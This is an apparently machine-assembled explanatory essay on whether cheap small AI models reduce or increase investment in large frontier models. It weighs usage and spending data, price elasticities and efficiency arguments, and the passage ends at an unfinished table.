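# Do small capable AI models reduce or increase investment in large risky ones?

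## The question and the quantities it involves

A small capable model is an AI model that costs much less to run than the strongest models available at the time and still does many of the same tasks acceptably. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Developers now sell both, and people who follow the industry disagree about how the cheap models affect investment in the expensive ones. If buyers can get most of what they need from a small model, the money for training ever larger ones may run out. Small models may instead bring in the customers and revenue that pay for the large ones, and give developers a reason to stay ahead of cheaper rivals. People concerned with AI safety care about the answer because they expect the worst dangers to appear first in the largest models.

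### Training a model and running it

Most of the models in this debate are language models, which are neural networks that take in and produce text. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that link its parts, and a developer sets those numbers by training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. In post-training, the developer refines the result with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model.

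Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Developers measure and price it in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. They usually charge more per token for the text the model produces than for the text the customer sends.

A developer pays for a training run before the model earns anything, and the run costs the same whether the model then answers ten questions or ten billion. Inference costs money with every answer. A developer that spends *F* on development, charges *p* per unit of use, spends *c* to supply each unit, and sells *q* units makes a profit only when (*p* − *c*) × *q* is greater than *F*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "profitable on inference" and would be very profitable if it did not pay for training. The programmer Simon Willison copied the remark to a weblog.

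*F* is larger than the cost of the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that under 10% of it went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. They estimated final runs' share at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, though with wide margins of error. *F* also includes staff pay. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that researchers' and engineers' pay made up 29–49% of development cost.

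### What makes a model small

People measure the size of a model in several ways, and the measures can rank the same models differently.

The oldest measure of a model's size is its number of parameters. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and some developers put both the total and the active number in the name. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, for example, has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token. The total largely determines how much memory a model needs, and the active number largely determines how much computation each token takes. This model is therefore fairly big for a home computer in terms of memory, though it needs very little computation per token.

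Models can also be ranked by training compute, the amount of computation used to train them. OpenAI very likely used less of it for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods, which had come to improve models far more per dollar than additional pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

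Buyers see a model's price per token, but that price can mislead. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on software that sends each request to a suitable model, compares two very cheap models, Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano. Their listed input prices were the same and Qwen's output price was lower, yet Qwen cost 29% more per query because it used more tokens. A model that is cheap per token may also fail at the job. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports an experiment on giving cheaper models more computation per task. When the models answered directly, two of the five lower-priced ones solved none of the 30 command-line tasks. For investment, cost per finished task is probably the most important measure, because it determines whether a buyer saves money by switching to a small model.

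### Why large models cause more concern

The usual reason for treating large models as the riskier ones comes from a simple formula in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The formula is performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the investment in dollars, *f*ₕ is the number of operations the hardware provides for that money, and *f*ₐ is the performance the algorithms achieve with those operations. Both functions improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance becomes cheaper to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. This helps the biggest spenders too, so they stay ahead and keep reaching new capabilities first.

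Some of those capabilities could be dangerous, such as breaking into other people's computers, designing biological weapons or evading human control. Pilz and colleagues add that performance improves smoothly while capabilities may appear abruptly, so a developer may not know beforehand what its next large training run will produce. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

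Size is still only a rough guide. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Thompson also argues, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that the lead of big spenders will not last. The paper compares a developer limited to spending $1,000 a year on training with one who starts at the same sum and multiplies it by 3.6 every year. Both get the same improvements in chips and algorithms. The gap in performance widens for some years and then narrows, because each further multiplication of computation improves performance less. That result depends on measuring performance by prediction error or by benchmarks with a top score. A danger that begins at some threshold of ability could still appear first in the model with the larger budget, perhaps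 years earlier. Whether more small models would make the world safer is a separate question, since they also give more people access to AI abilities.

### Three meanings of investment

"Investment in large models" can refer to three different quantities:

- **Spending on the largest training runs.** This bears most directly on the safety concern, because it determines how far the frontier moves.
- **Total capital spending on AI computing.** This is the money that goes into data centres and chips, whatever they later run.
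- **The number of developers at the frontier.** Two companies spending $5 billion each and ten spending $1 billion each have the same combined budget, but the largest run and the difficulty of getting everyone to agree on precautions would differ a great deal.

News reports tend to concentrate on capital spending, which is a poor measure of the other two quantities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total spending on AI data centres and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. Yet the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest was used for other purposes, such as running other companies' models and choosing advertisements and posts for social media feeds. OpenAI alone used perhaps 10–15% of the supply. About half of its computing in 2025 went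 to research and development and half to serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If only a tenth of the research and development half went to final training runs, as in 2024, the runs behind OpenAI's released models took well under 1% of the world's AI computing, and a large change in their size would barely affect the total.

Two of these quantities moved in opposite directions at OpenAI. The final training run probably shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI notes, the company's projected spending on research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and the electrical capacity of the data centres it used tripled during 2025. Someone looking only at the named models would have seen a retreat from scale despite this growth.

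The number of developers can also change separately. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that the company should soon release a small model, about as capable as GPT-3, that people could run at home. The email came out during a lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Under that plan, the small model would have reduced the number of competitors without reducing OpenAI's spending on its own large runs.

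### The two arguments

The case for a substitution effect is that the success of small models lowers investment in large ones below what it would otherwise have been. Versions of it circulate in the industry: Fortune (2025) reported that AI insiders expected a shift from massive, expensive models to small specialised ones. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Most of the tasks people pay AI to do do not need a frontier model.
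2. Buyers notice this and move those tasks to cheaper models.
3. A developer can therefore expect to earn less from its next large training run.
4. Developers and their funders respond to the lower expected return by spending less on such runs.

The case for a proliferation effect is that small models raise investment in large ones, or the number of developers building them, above what it would otherwise have been:

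1. Cheap models widen the market for AI and supply revenue that developers can put into large runs.
2. The same gains in efficiency that make small models good also make a large run more productive, so a dollar spent on one buys more.
3. Rivals with cheap models catch up quickly, which forces the leaders to move ahead or lose their customers.
4. Developers therefore spend more on large runs, or more developers attempt them.

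The substitution argument can fail even if nearly everyone switches to small models for nearly everything. If 90% of tasks move to small models but companies will pay most for the remaining 10%, the frontier developer loses much of its traffic but little of its profit. The argument can also fail at the last step, if funders care about reaching some future capability first and accept poor returns on the way there. The proliferation argument has a gap at its first step, because the revenue from a cheap model may go to a company that doesn't intend to train a large one. Greater efficiency also lets a developer build a better model for the same money or the same model for less, and the efficiency gain alone doesn't determine which it will choose.

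Perhaps the deepest disagreement is over how a short lead affects a developer's incentive to invest. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on a personal computer reached frontier abilities within a year, and concluded that companies "face pressure to continue developing better models". But a short lead also leaves developers less time to earn back the cost of each training run, so the same finding also supports the argument that small models reduce investment in large ones.

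The proliferation effect is different from diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more people. Diffusion can happen without anyone training a new model, as when a million people download a finished one.

### What would otherwise have happened

Both effects are defined relative to a world in which small models had done less well. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on its largest run last year and would have spent $4 billion this year without cheap competition. Its board sees customers moving to small models and approves $2.5 billion instead. Spending has more than doubled, but the substitution effect has still removed $1.5 billion. Rising budgets therefore do not refute the substitution argument, though they do show that the effect has not been strong enough to stop the largest runs from growing. Falling budgets do not prove the argument either, because they can have other causes.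 GPT-5's training run seems to have been smaller mainly because of better post-training and the hurry to match competitors, and there is little sign that OpenAI had lost interest in scale.

Nobody can observe a world without small models, so the evidence has to come from the separate steps through which they could affect investment. Researchers can check whether buyers switch to small models, whether that switching cuts frontier developers' earnings, and whether a cheap rival's arrival was followed by budget changes that other causes do not explain.

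### Two statements from 2023

The idea that giant models were becoming obsolete was already circulating in the spring of 2023. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked internal Google memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The employee, whom Love (2023) identified as the engineer Luke Sernau, wrote that "giant models are slowing us down."

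Sernau's reasoning started from LLaMA, a family of fairly small models by Meta whose parameters had leaked that March. Hobbyists were adapting it for about $100 each time by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Such add-ons can build on one another, whereas a company that trains a new large model from scratch loses the improvements made to the old one. Sernau thought small models would overtake large ones this way, and that customers would not pay for a restricted product when free ones were comparable. Some of the evidence was weak. One $300 model had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot in a test judged by GPT-4, a method Sernau called suspect. The hobbyists had also started from a model that Meta had paid to train.

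Altman made his remark a few weeks earlier, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported that he thought the field was "at the end of the era" of giant models and would find other ways to improve them. GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train, and Meyer relayed a suggestion that expense prompted the comment. The fuller account in The Decoder's *Large language models* suggests that Altman meant something narrower. He compared the race for parameters to the old race for faster clock speeds in computer chips, which buyers eventually stopped caring about even as the chips kept improving. He added that parameter counts might still grow.

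That claim is about one measure of size, and it is compatible with spending far more on training. Altman apparently felt misread. *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) reports a participant's account of a private meeting in London that May, in which Altman told developers that OpenAI would keep making larger models, but two or three times the size of GPT-4 rather than millions of times. The Decoder reported that by 2026 Altman was arguing, while speaking at Stanford, that the data clearly supported continued scaling.

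## How buyers respond when cheaper models are good enough

The substitution argument starts from the claim that most of the tasks people pay AI to do don't need a frontier model, and this looks broadly right. It then claims that buyers move those tasks to cheaper models as a result, which was mostly wrong in 2025 but became much more accurate during 2026. Even when buyers do switch, total spending may not fall, because they may use many more tokens when each one costs less.

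### How much ability the work needs

Researchers at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, made a well-known case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and calls on other software along the way. It argues that agents rarely use the breadth of a large model because most steps are narrow and repetitive, such as picking a tool, pulling a date out of an email, or filling in a form for another program to read. It defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion parameters. The researchers estimated that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. They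 advised companies to record an agent's requests, sort them into recurring tasks, train a small model for each, and keep a large model for the rest.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates how many requests small models could take over in three open-source agents: about 40% in Open Operator, 60% in MetaGPT and 70% in Cradle. These estimates are judgements based on how the agents work, and were not tested by swapping in small models. The remaining requests would be the hard ones, for which buyers would presumably pay most.

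Belcak and colleagues considered two objections to their argument. The first is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, which may help even on narrow tasks. The second is that a big provider that keeps one large model busy may serve a request more cheaply than a company whose small models sit idle most of the time. They granted that the second point depends on the case. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time finishes without a mistake in about 61% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 95%. A buyer can therefore have good reason to pay for the better model even when the cheaper one gets nearly every step right.

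Usage records also suggest that most work doesn't need the best models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business use of AI on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. They ranked the models with an index that combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring roughly 0.6 or less. By the investor Tunguz's count in 2026, 84% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models below the state of the art. Six models produced most of those tokens, with about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model.

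The capability buyers need varies a lot by task. Programming made up nearly half of recent OpenRouter use in the data of Demirer and colleagues. Programmers chose the most capable models, with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Prices don't closely follow the stakes of the work. Developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank highly), but only $0.16 for legal work.

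Buyers' standard for good enough has also been rising. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 in December. The price of GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold over two years, yet the average price paid per token stayed fairly steady during 2025 because buyers kept moving to better models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis discuss this in a 2026 successor with the same main title, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. A passage that asator reproduced from it in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* says, "Firms are not simply buying the same intelligence more cheaply". If that continues, most tasks could run on cheap models at any given moment, so the first premise would be true every year, but demand for ability would keep growing and frontier models would never lose their customers for long.

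### Why buyers stayed with expensive models in 2025

The first serious test of the second premise produced evidence against it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open-weight and closed models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so competition between hosts pushes its price down towards the cost of the computation, while a closed model has one seller or a few that charge the same. The average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of the tokens processed and about 96% of the revenue.

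Some buyers were paying more for a model that scored lower on tests. Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding problems. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models received 63–88% less use than closed models with comparable prices and scores, though some versions of the estimate were too imprecise to rule out there being no difference. When they simulated a market in which buyers left a closed model whenever an open one was cheaper and scored higher, the average price fell by about 70%.

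This has two possible explanations. The tests may have missed something buyers care about, such as reliability on long jobs, so the cheaper models were not really good enough. Or the models were good enough, but habit, existing contracts, or distrust of unfamiliar suppliers kept buyers from switching. Only the second explanation suggests that buyers will switch later. Nagle and Yue could not separate the two with their data.

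Firms also did little to sort work among models by difficulty. In the Azure records that Demirer and colleagues examined, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models used one of them for over 90% of their work. They seem to have been trying models out rather than sending each task to the cheapest model that could do it.

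In all figures on open and closed models, the share of open models is only a rough proxy for the share of small ones. Google's Gemini Flash models are cheap but closed, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with plans to publish its parameters, has 2.8 trillion of them.

### The change on OpenRouter in 2026

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimated OpenRouter's weekly traffic at three dates. The four US developers in the table are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The last column is the total minus traffic to their closed models, so it includes the few open models they released.

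| Week beginning | All tokens (trillion) | Closed models of four US developers (trillion) | Their share | All other models (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

During the first year, traffic to the four developers' closed models grew about as fast as the whole market, which grew fourteenfold. Over the next six months, their traffic nearly tripled while everyone else's grew almost sixteenfold. In a separate count in June 2026, Tunguz found that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. So the preference for closed models that Nagle and Yue found did not last, at least on this marketplace, and it was probably due in part to habit.

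Although the table shows frontier developers losing share, total use of the four companies' closed models rose about 39-fold over eighteen months, so they mostly lost a share of new work. Some buyers did leave outright. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

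OpenRouter's users are also unrepresentative of the wider market, of which Nagle and Yue estimated it handled around 1% or less. They have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are more likely than most buyers to try a cheaper model. This made their loyalty to closed models in 2025 more striking, since the wider market was presumably even more loyal. In the 2026 data, the fall from 62% to 23% probably overstates what happened elsewhere for the same reason. The data also exclude large companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, and some of the growth in total tokens may come from customers who used to buy elsewhere.

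Token share is also a poor guide to spending. In 2025, closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. If the same ratio held in July 2026 between the four developers' closed models and all other models, those developers would have collected about 64% of spending with 23% of the tokens. The actual ratio may have been quite different.

### What companies paid for Claude Fable 5

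Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bills, publishes dollar figures for AI payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, which are smaller on average than US businesses generally. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Citing Ramp's data, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable had reached 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic two months after its release and then stalled. *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) reported that its adoption lagged behind that of Anthropic's earlier frontier models. Companies were keeping Fable for the most complex tasks and using cheaper models for the rest. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, a venture capital firm that has invested $1 billion in Anthropic.

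Ramp's own breakdown for July, copied in Willison's (2026) note on *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, gives Fable a lower share, 8.0%. The shares of the ten models listed add up to only 63%, so the total evidently includes spending that isn't assigned to any of them, perhaps on subscriptions that cover several models. Without the unassigned spending, Fable's share is 12.7%. The two published figures may therefore describe much the same spending as shares of different totals. They may also cover different weeks, since the 8.0% is for July alone. By any of these measures, Fable received roughly a tenth of the spending.

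The US government complicated the launch. According to Landymore, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign customers on national security grounds, and later lifted the order. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *7月美国AI消费* (2026), reports that Anthropic took the model down for a time and restored it on 1 July, and that its price changed several times that month. The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes a dip in Anthropic's revenue growth in June largely to the limits. June's figures are therefore a poor measure of demand, and July's are distorted too. But the restriction is a weak explanation for the plateau in August, because the model had been back for weeks by then. If the order affected only foreign customers, it should also have had little direct effect on Ramp's American sample.

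The money that did not go to Fable went largely to other able models. In July, 28.0% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic went to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token as Fable. Opus 5, which is smaller and cheaper than Fable, came out in late July and soon overtook Fable. Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest model family, took 1.0%, partly because even heavy use of a cheap model adds up to little money. Fable also brought in only about three-quarters as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model with a lower price. These figures show that companies resist paying a premium for the very top model, but they are weaker evidence that small models are replacing large ones.

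Fable's premium over its closest rivals was smaller in practice than in price per token. Taboga compares the cost of running one standard set of tests with each model, which accounts for some models using more tokens than others. The tests cost $5,631 with Fable 5, $3,753 with Opus 4.8, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Fable cost about 1.5 times as much as Opus 4.8 on the tests, compared with twice as much per token. GLM-5.2 cost an eighth as much as Fable, a large saving for any company whose work it can do.

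### When a lower price raises spending

Own-price elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity of a product that buyers purchase when its price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price *p*, the quantity is proportional to *p*^(−*e*). Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to *p*^(1−*e*). A price cut therefore raises spending only if the elasticity is greater than one.

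Suppose the price of a model falls to a tenth. If use grows 100-fold, spending grows tenfold, and the elasticity is 2. If use grows only fivefold, spending halves, and the elasticity is about 0.7. Buyers use far more AI in both cases, so we can't tell from growth in token use alone whether spending rose or fell.

Cross-price elasticity here is the percentage by which use of frontier models falls when small models become one per cent cheaper. The substitution argument holds only if this number is large. It can be close to zero even while use of small models grows rapidly, if people use them for jobs that nobody would have given to an expensive model. A high own-price elasticity for small models, meaning that their use rises sharply when their price falls, does not show that frontier models are keeping their business, because some of the extra use may have come from them.

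The same arithmetic applies to the rebound effect, the extra use that follows when a resource becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's total coal consumption, and economists call a rebound that strong the Jevons paradox. For AI, the resource is computation. If a new method halves the computation behind each token and competition halves the price, total computation rises only if buyers more than double the number of tokens they use, which again requires an elasticity above one.

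Demirer and colleagues made the most careful public attempt to measure how strongly buyers respond to price. They compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, because expensive models are usually better than cheap ones and people buy them for that reason. When one host changed its price, they checked how its daily token volume moved relative to that of the model's other hosts on the same day, adjusting for speed and for lasting differences between hosts. Across 32,539 observations, they estimated an elasticity of 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

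The estimate is also too high for the market as a whole. When a customer switches to a cheaper host, that host's sales rise, but the switch adds nothing to total sales. OpenRouter's software can also choose a host on price automatically, so part of the measured response comes from the software. The elasticity of total demand must be smaller than 1.11, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that a Jevons paradox was unlikely in the short run. They left the longer run open, since companies need time to find uses for cheaper AI and build products around it. The abstract of the 2026 successor does not report an elasticity.

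Longer-run evidence is more favourable to the rebound, but harder to interpret. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The fall sped up from May 2024, when, according to Du, competition replaced technical progress as the main cause. Spending rose over the same years. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026), firms reported spending $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. That looks like an elasticity above one. But the models also improved enormously, and many people learned what to use them for, so demand would have grown even if prices had not fallen. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that companies that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as many output tokens by March 2026. A lower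 price per token can hardly explain that growth, because OpenAI covers this use in a subscription and does not bill it separately by the token.

Some forecasts of a very strong rebound assume that agents will work day and night without anyone directing them. Businesses show little sign of using such agents so far. Stevens (2026), *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, uses Ramp's figures to show that businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as ordinary card spending does. People at work still drive most of the demand, which limits how fast it can grow for now, but it could grow much faster if that changed.

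### Whether cheap launches take work from the frontier

Nobody has published a good estimate of the cross-price elasticity between small and frontier models. The nearest evidence comes from studies of model releases. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some releases mainly drew in new users and others mainly took usage from rivals. Demirer and colleagues extended this work by tracking the most popular existing models for about 20 days before and after a launch.

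When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models hardly changed. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash the same month, a fast, cheap model well short of the frontier, total use on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, and no rival visibly lost traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern. But when Google released a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, demand for two established competitors flattened as its share rose.

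These cases suggest that in 2025 cheap models were mostly used for new work, while frontier models competed with one another and with their own predecessors. The method is rough, since a big customer who happened to join OpenRouter in launch week would look like market growth. Twenty days is also too short to detect a company that tests a cheap model in March and switches fully to it in June. The 2026 traffic figures are consistent with this slower switching, but they can't show it directly, because nobody knows how much the four US developers would have sold if cheap rivals had been worse.

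### The price cuts of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026 the leading developers cut their own prices, which gives a rough test of market-wide elasticity. Buyers were already moving to cheaper models. An index of spending on language models had fallen by June, and Citadel Securities, in *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* (2026), took the fall as a possible sign of this shift. The company that compiles the index warned that price cuts alone could produce the same fall. In September Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported Ramp's finding that the effective price companies paid per token had dropped 41% since March.

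OpenAI then halved the price of GPT-6, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus 5.5. Companies bought more tokens, but their spending grew by only 1.5% over August and September, after 42% in July, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic said in a filing that price cuts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reported that spending rose 1.65% in October to a new record. In *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026), Kharazian put the rise in token spending at 0.6% for November, when Thanksgiving held spending back. OpenAI's sales to these companies were falling while Anthropic's rose.

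When prices fall and spending stays flat, use must have grown just enough to offset the cut, which implies an elasticity of about one. The true response to price was probably weaker, since demand was growing anyway. For example, if prices halved and use doubled, but use would have risen by 30% without the cut, the elasticity is about 0.6. But companies had only two or three months to respond, so some of the new use may not have appeared yet. The figures are close to what Demirer and colleagues found a year earlier by a different method.

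Kharazian blames cheap models for much of the slowdown. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) names capable "lite" models, and models that use fewer tokens for particular business jobs, as threats to revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* also identifies these companies' reliance on rising business spending on frontier models as a danger. This explanation is plausible, but another possible cause is that fewer new customers were arriving. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July and by 0.34 in August, and that slowing has no obvious connection with small models.

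July's jump in spending counts against the substitution argument. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and Anthropic brought back Fable 5 that month. Among the 1% of companies that spent most on AI, median spending per employee rose from under $5,000 in June to $7,400 in July, 凤凰网 reports. One month can't establish a cause, but the heaviest buyers still seem to spend more when a better model appears. They matter far more to a frontier developer's income than the many companies for which a cheap model is good enough.

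Even a strong rebound would not by itself lead to larger training runs. The extra tokens are inference, and chips that are serving customers are not training the next model. Sales add to the training budget only through the total margin, (*p* − *c*) × *q* in the notation used earlier. A developer that charges 10 for a unit of use that costs 4 to supply earns a margin of 6. If it halves its price and sells two units instead of one, its revenue is unchanged. Its total margin falls to 2 if each unit still costs 4, but stays at 6 if the unit cost has also halved. At an elasticity of one, then, a price cut leaves as much money for training as before only if the developer's unit costs fall by the same proportion as its prices.

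## What efficiency gains do to the budget for the largest model

The methods that make small models good, such as better network design or cleaner training data, usually help large ones too. The proliferation argument depends on developers using these methods to build stronger models, and perhaps raising the budget to get more out of them. If developers instead built models no stronger than before and kept the savings, the largest training runs would shrink.

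Researchers measure efficiency gains by effective compute, which is the computation used in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with a plausible range of 2× to 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates 16× to 60× a year. It tracks the model that used the least computation to reach each level of ability, so it is a better guide to how quickly others catch up than to how much the leader gains.

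### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives each developer more performance for its budget (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, whose spending stays constant. An ability they call Capability X appears once a model's performance passes a threshold. At first, nobody can reach it. The large investor can reach it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second and the individual after a third. By then, the large investor's models are far beyond X.

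The biggest spenders therefore usually develop new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, though Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. So a specialised biological model could be dangerous without a frontier budget.

The leader's advantage also depends on extra performance remaining useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a bigger budget can hardly improve on that. On tasks with such a ceiling, the leader stops gaining while everyone else keeps catching up. But a trading firm or a litigant is competing against an opponent, and may profit greatly from a model only slightly better than the other side's. Leaders can also keep their best methods secret and design their own chips, so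 they may gain more from new methods than smaller rivals do.

The basic version of this model takes budgets as given. Pilz and colleagues observe that the largest investors have been raising their budgets quickly, which widens their lead, but the model doesn't explain why a developer would keep spending the same amount once it can get the same result for less.

### Amodei's claim that companies spend more

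The best-known answer is in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come close to US models at a lower cost. Amodei described efficiency gains as "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 2, a developer pays $5 million for a result that used to cost $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

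Amodei wrote that efficiency gains typically cause companies "to spend more, not less, on training models", because a more intelligent system is so valuable. Later in the essay he makes a weaker claim, that developers put their savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend". He expected budgets to keep rising, but under the weaker claim they would have risen anyway, and efficiency gains only let developers train a smarter model for the same money.

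In one version, efficiency gains lead companies to spend more than they had planned on the largest training runs. In the other, companies spend what they had planned and get stronger models for the same money. Both versions contradict the idea that efficiency saves money at the frontier.

Amodei's claim carries some weight because he knows from the inside how one such company sets its budget. But he also raises money for large training runs and was arguing in that essay for tighter controls on chip exports, and he gave no direct evidence there of what budgets would have been without the gains. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted that several developers would soon produce models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. He thought the new fact was the presence of another competitor. That claim is about the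 number of developers at the frontier, and it could be right even if no single company changed its plans.

### When greater efficiency justifies a larger budget

A simple calculation shows when each version of the claim would be true. Suppose a developer spends *C* on its largest training run and gets *g* units of effective compute per dollar, so the run contains *x* = *gC* units. Let *V*(*x*) be what the finished model is worth to the developer, in sales or anything else it cares about. The developer chooses *C* to make *V*(*gC*) − *C* as large as possible. At the best choice, the last dollar it spends adds exactly one dollar of value:

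*g* × *V*′(*gC*) = 1

*V*′ is the value of one more unit of effective compute, and it falls as the model gets bigger. The effect of quadrupling efficiency depends on how quickly *V*′ falls. In the table, *v* is a constant that sets the scale.

| Value of the model, *V*(*x*) | Best spending, *C* | Spending after *g* quadruples | Effective compute after *g* quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
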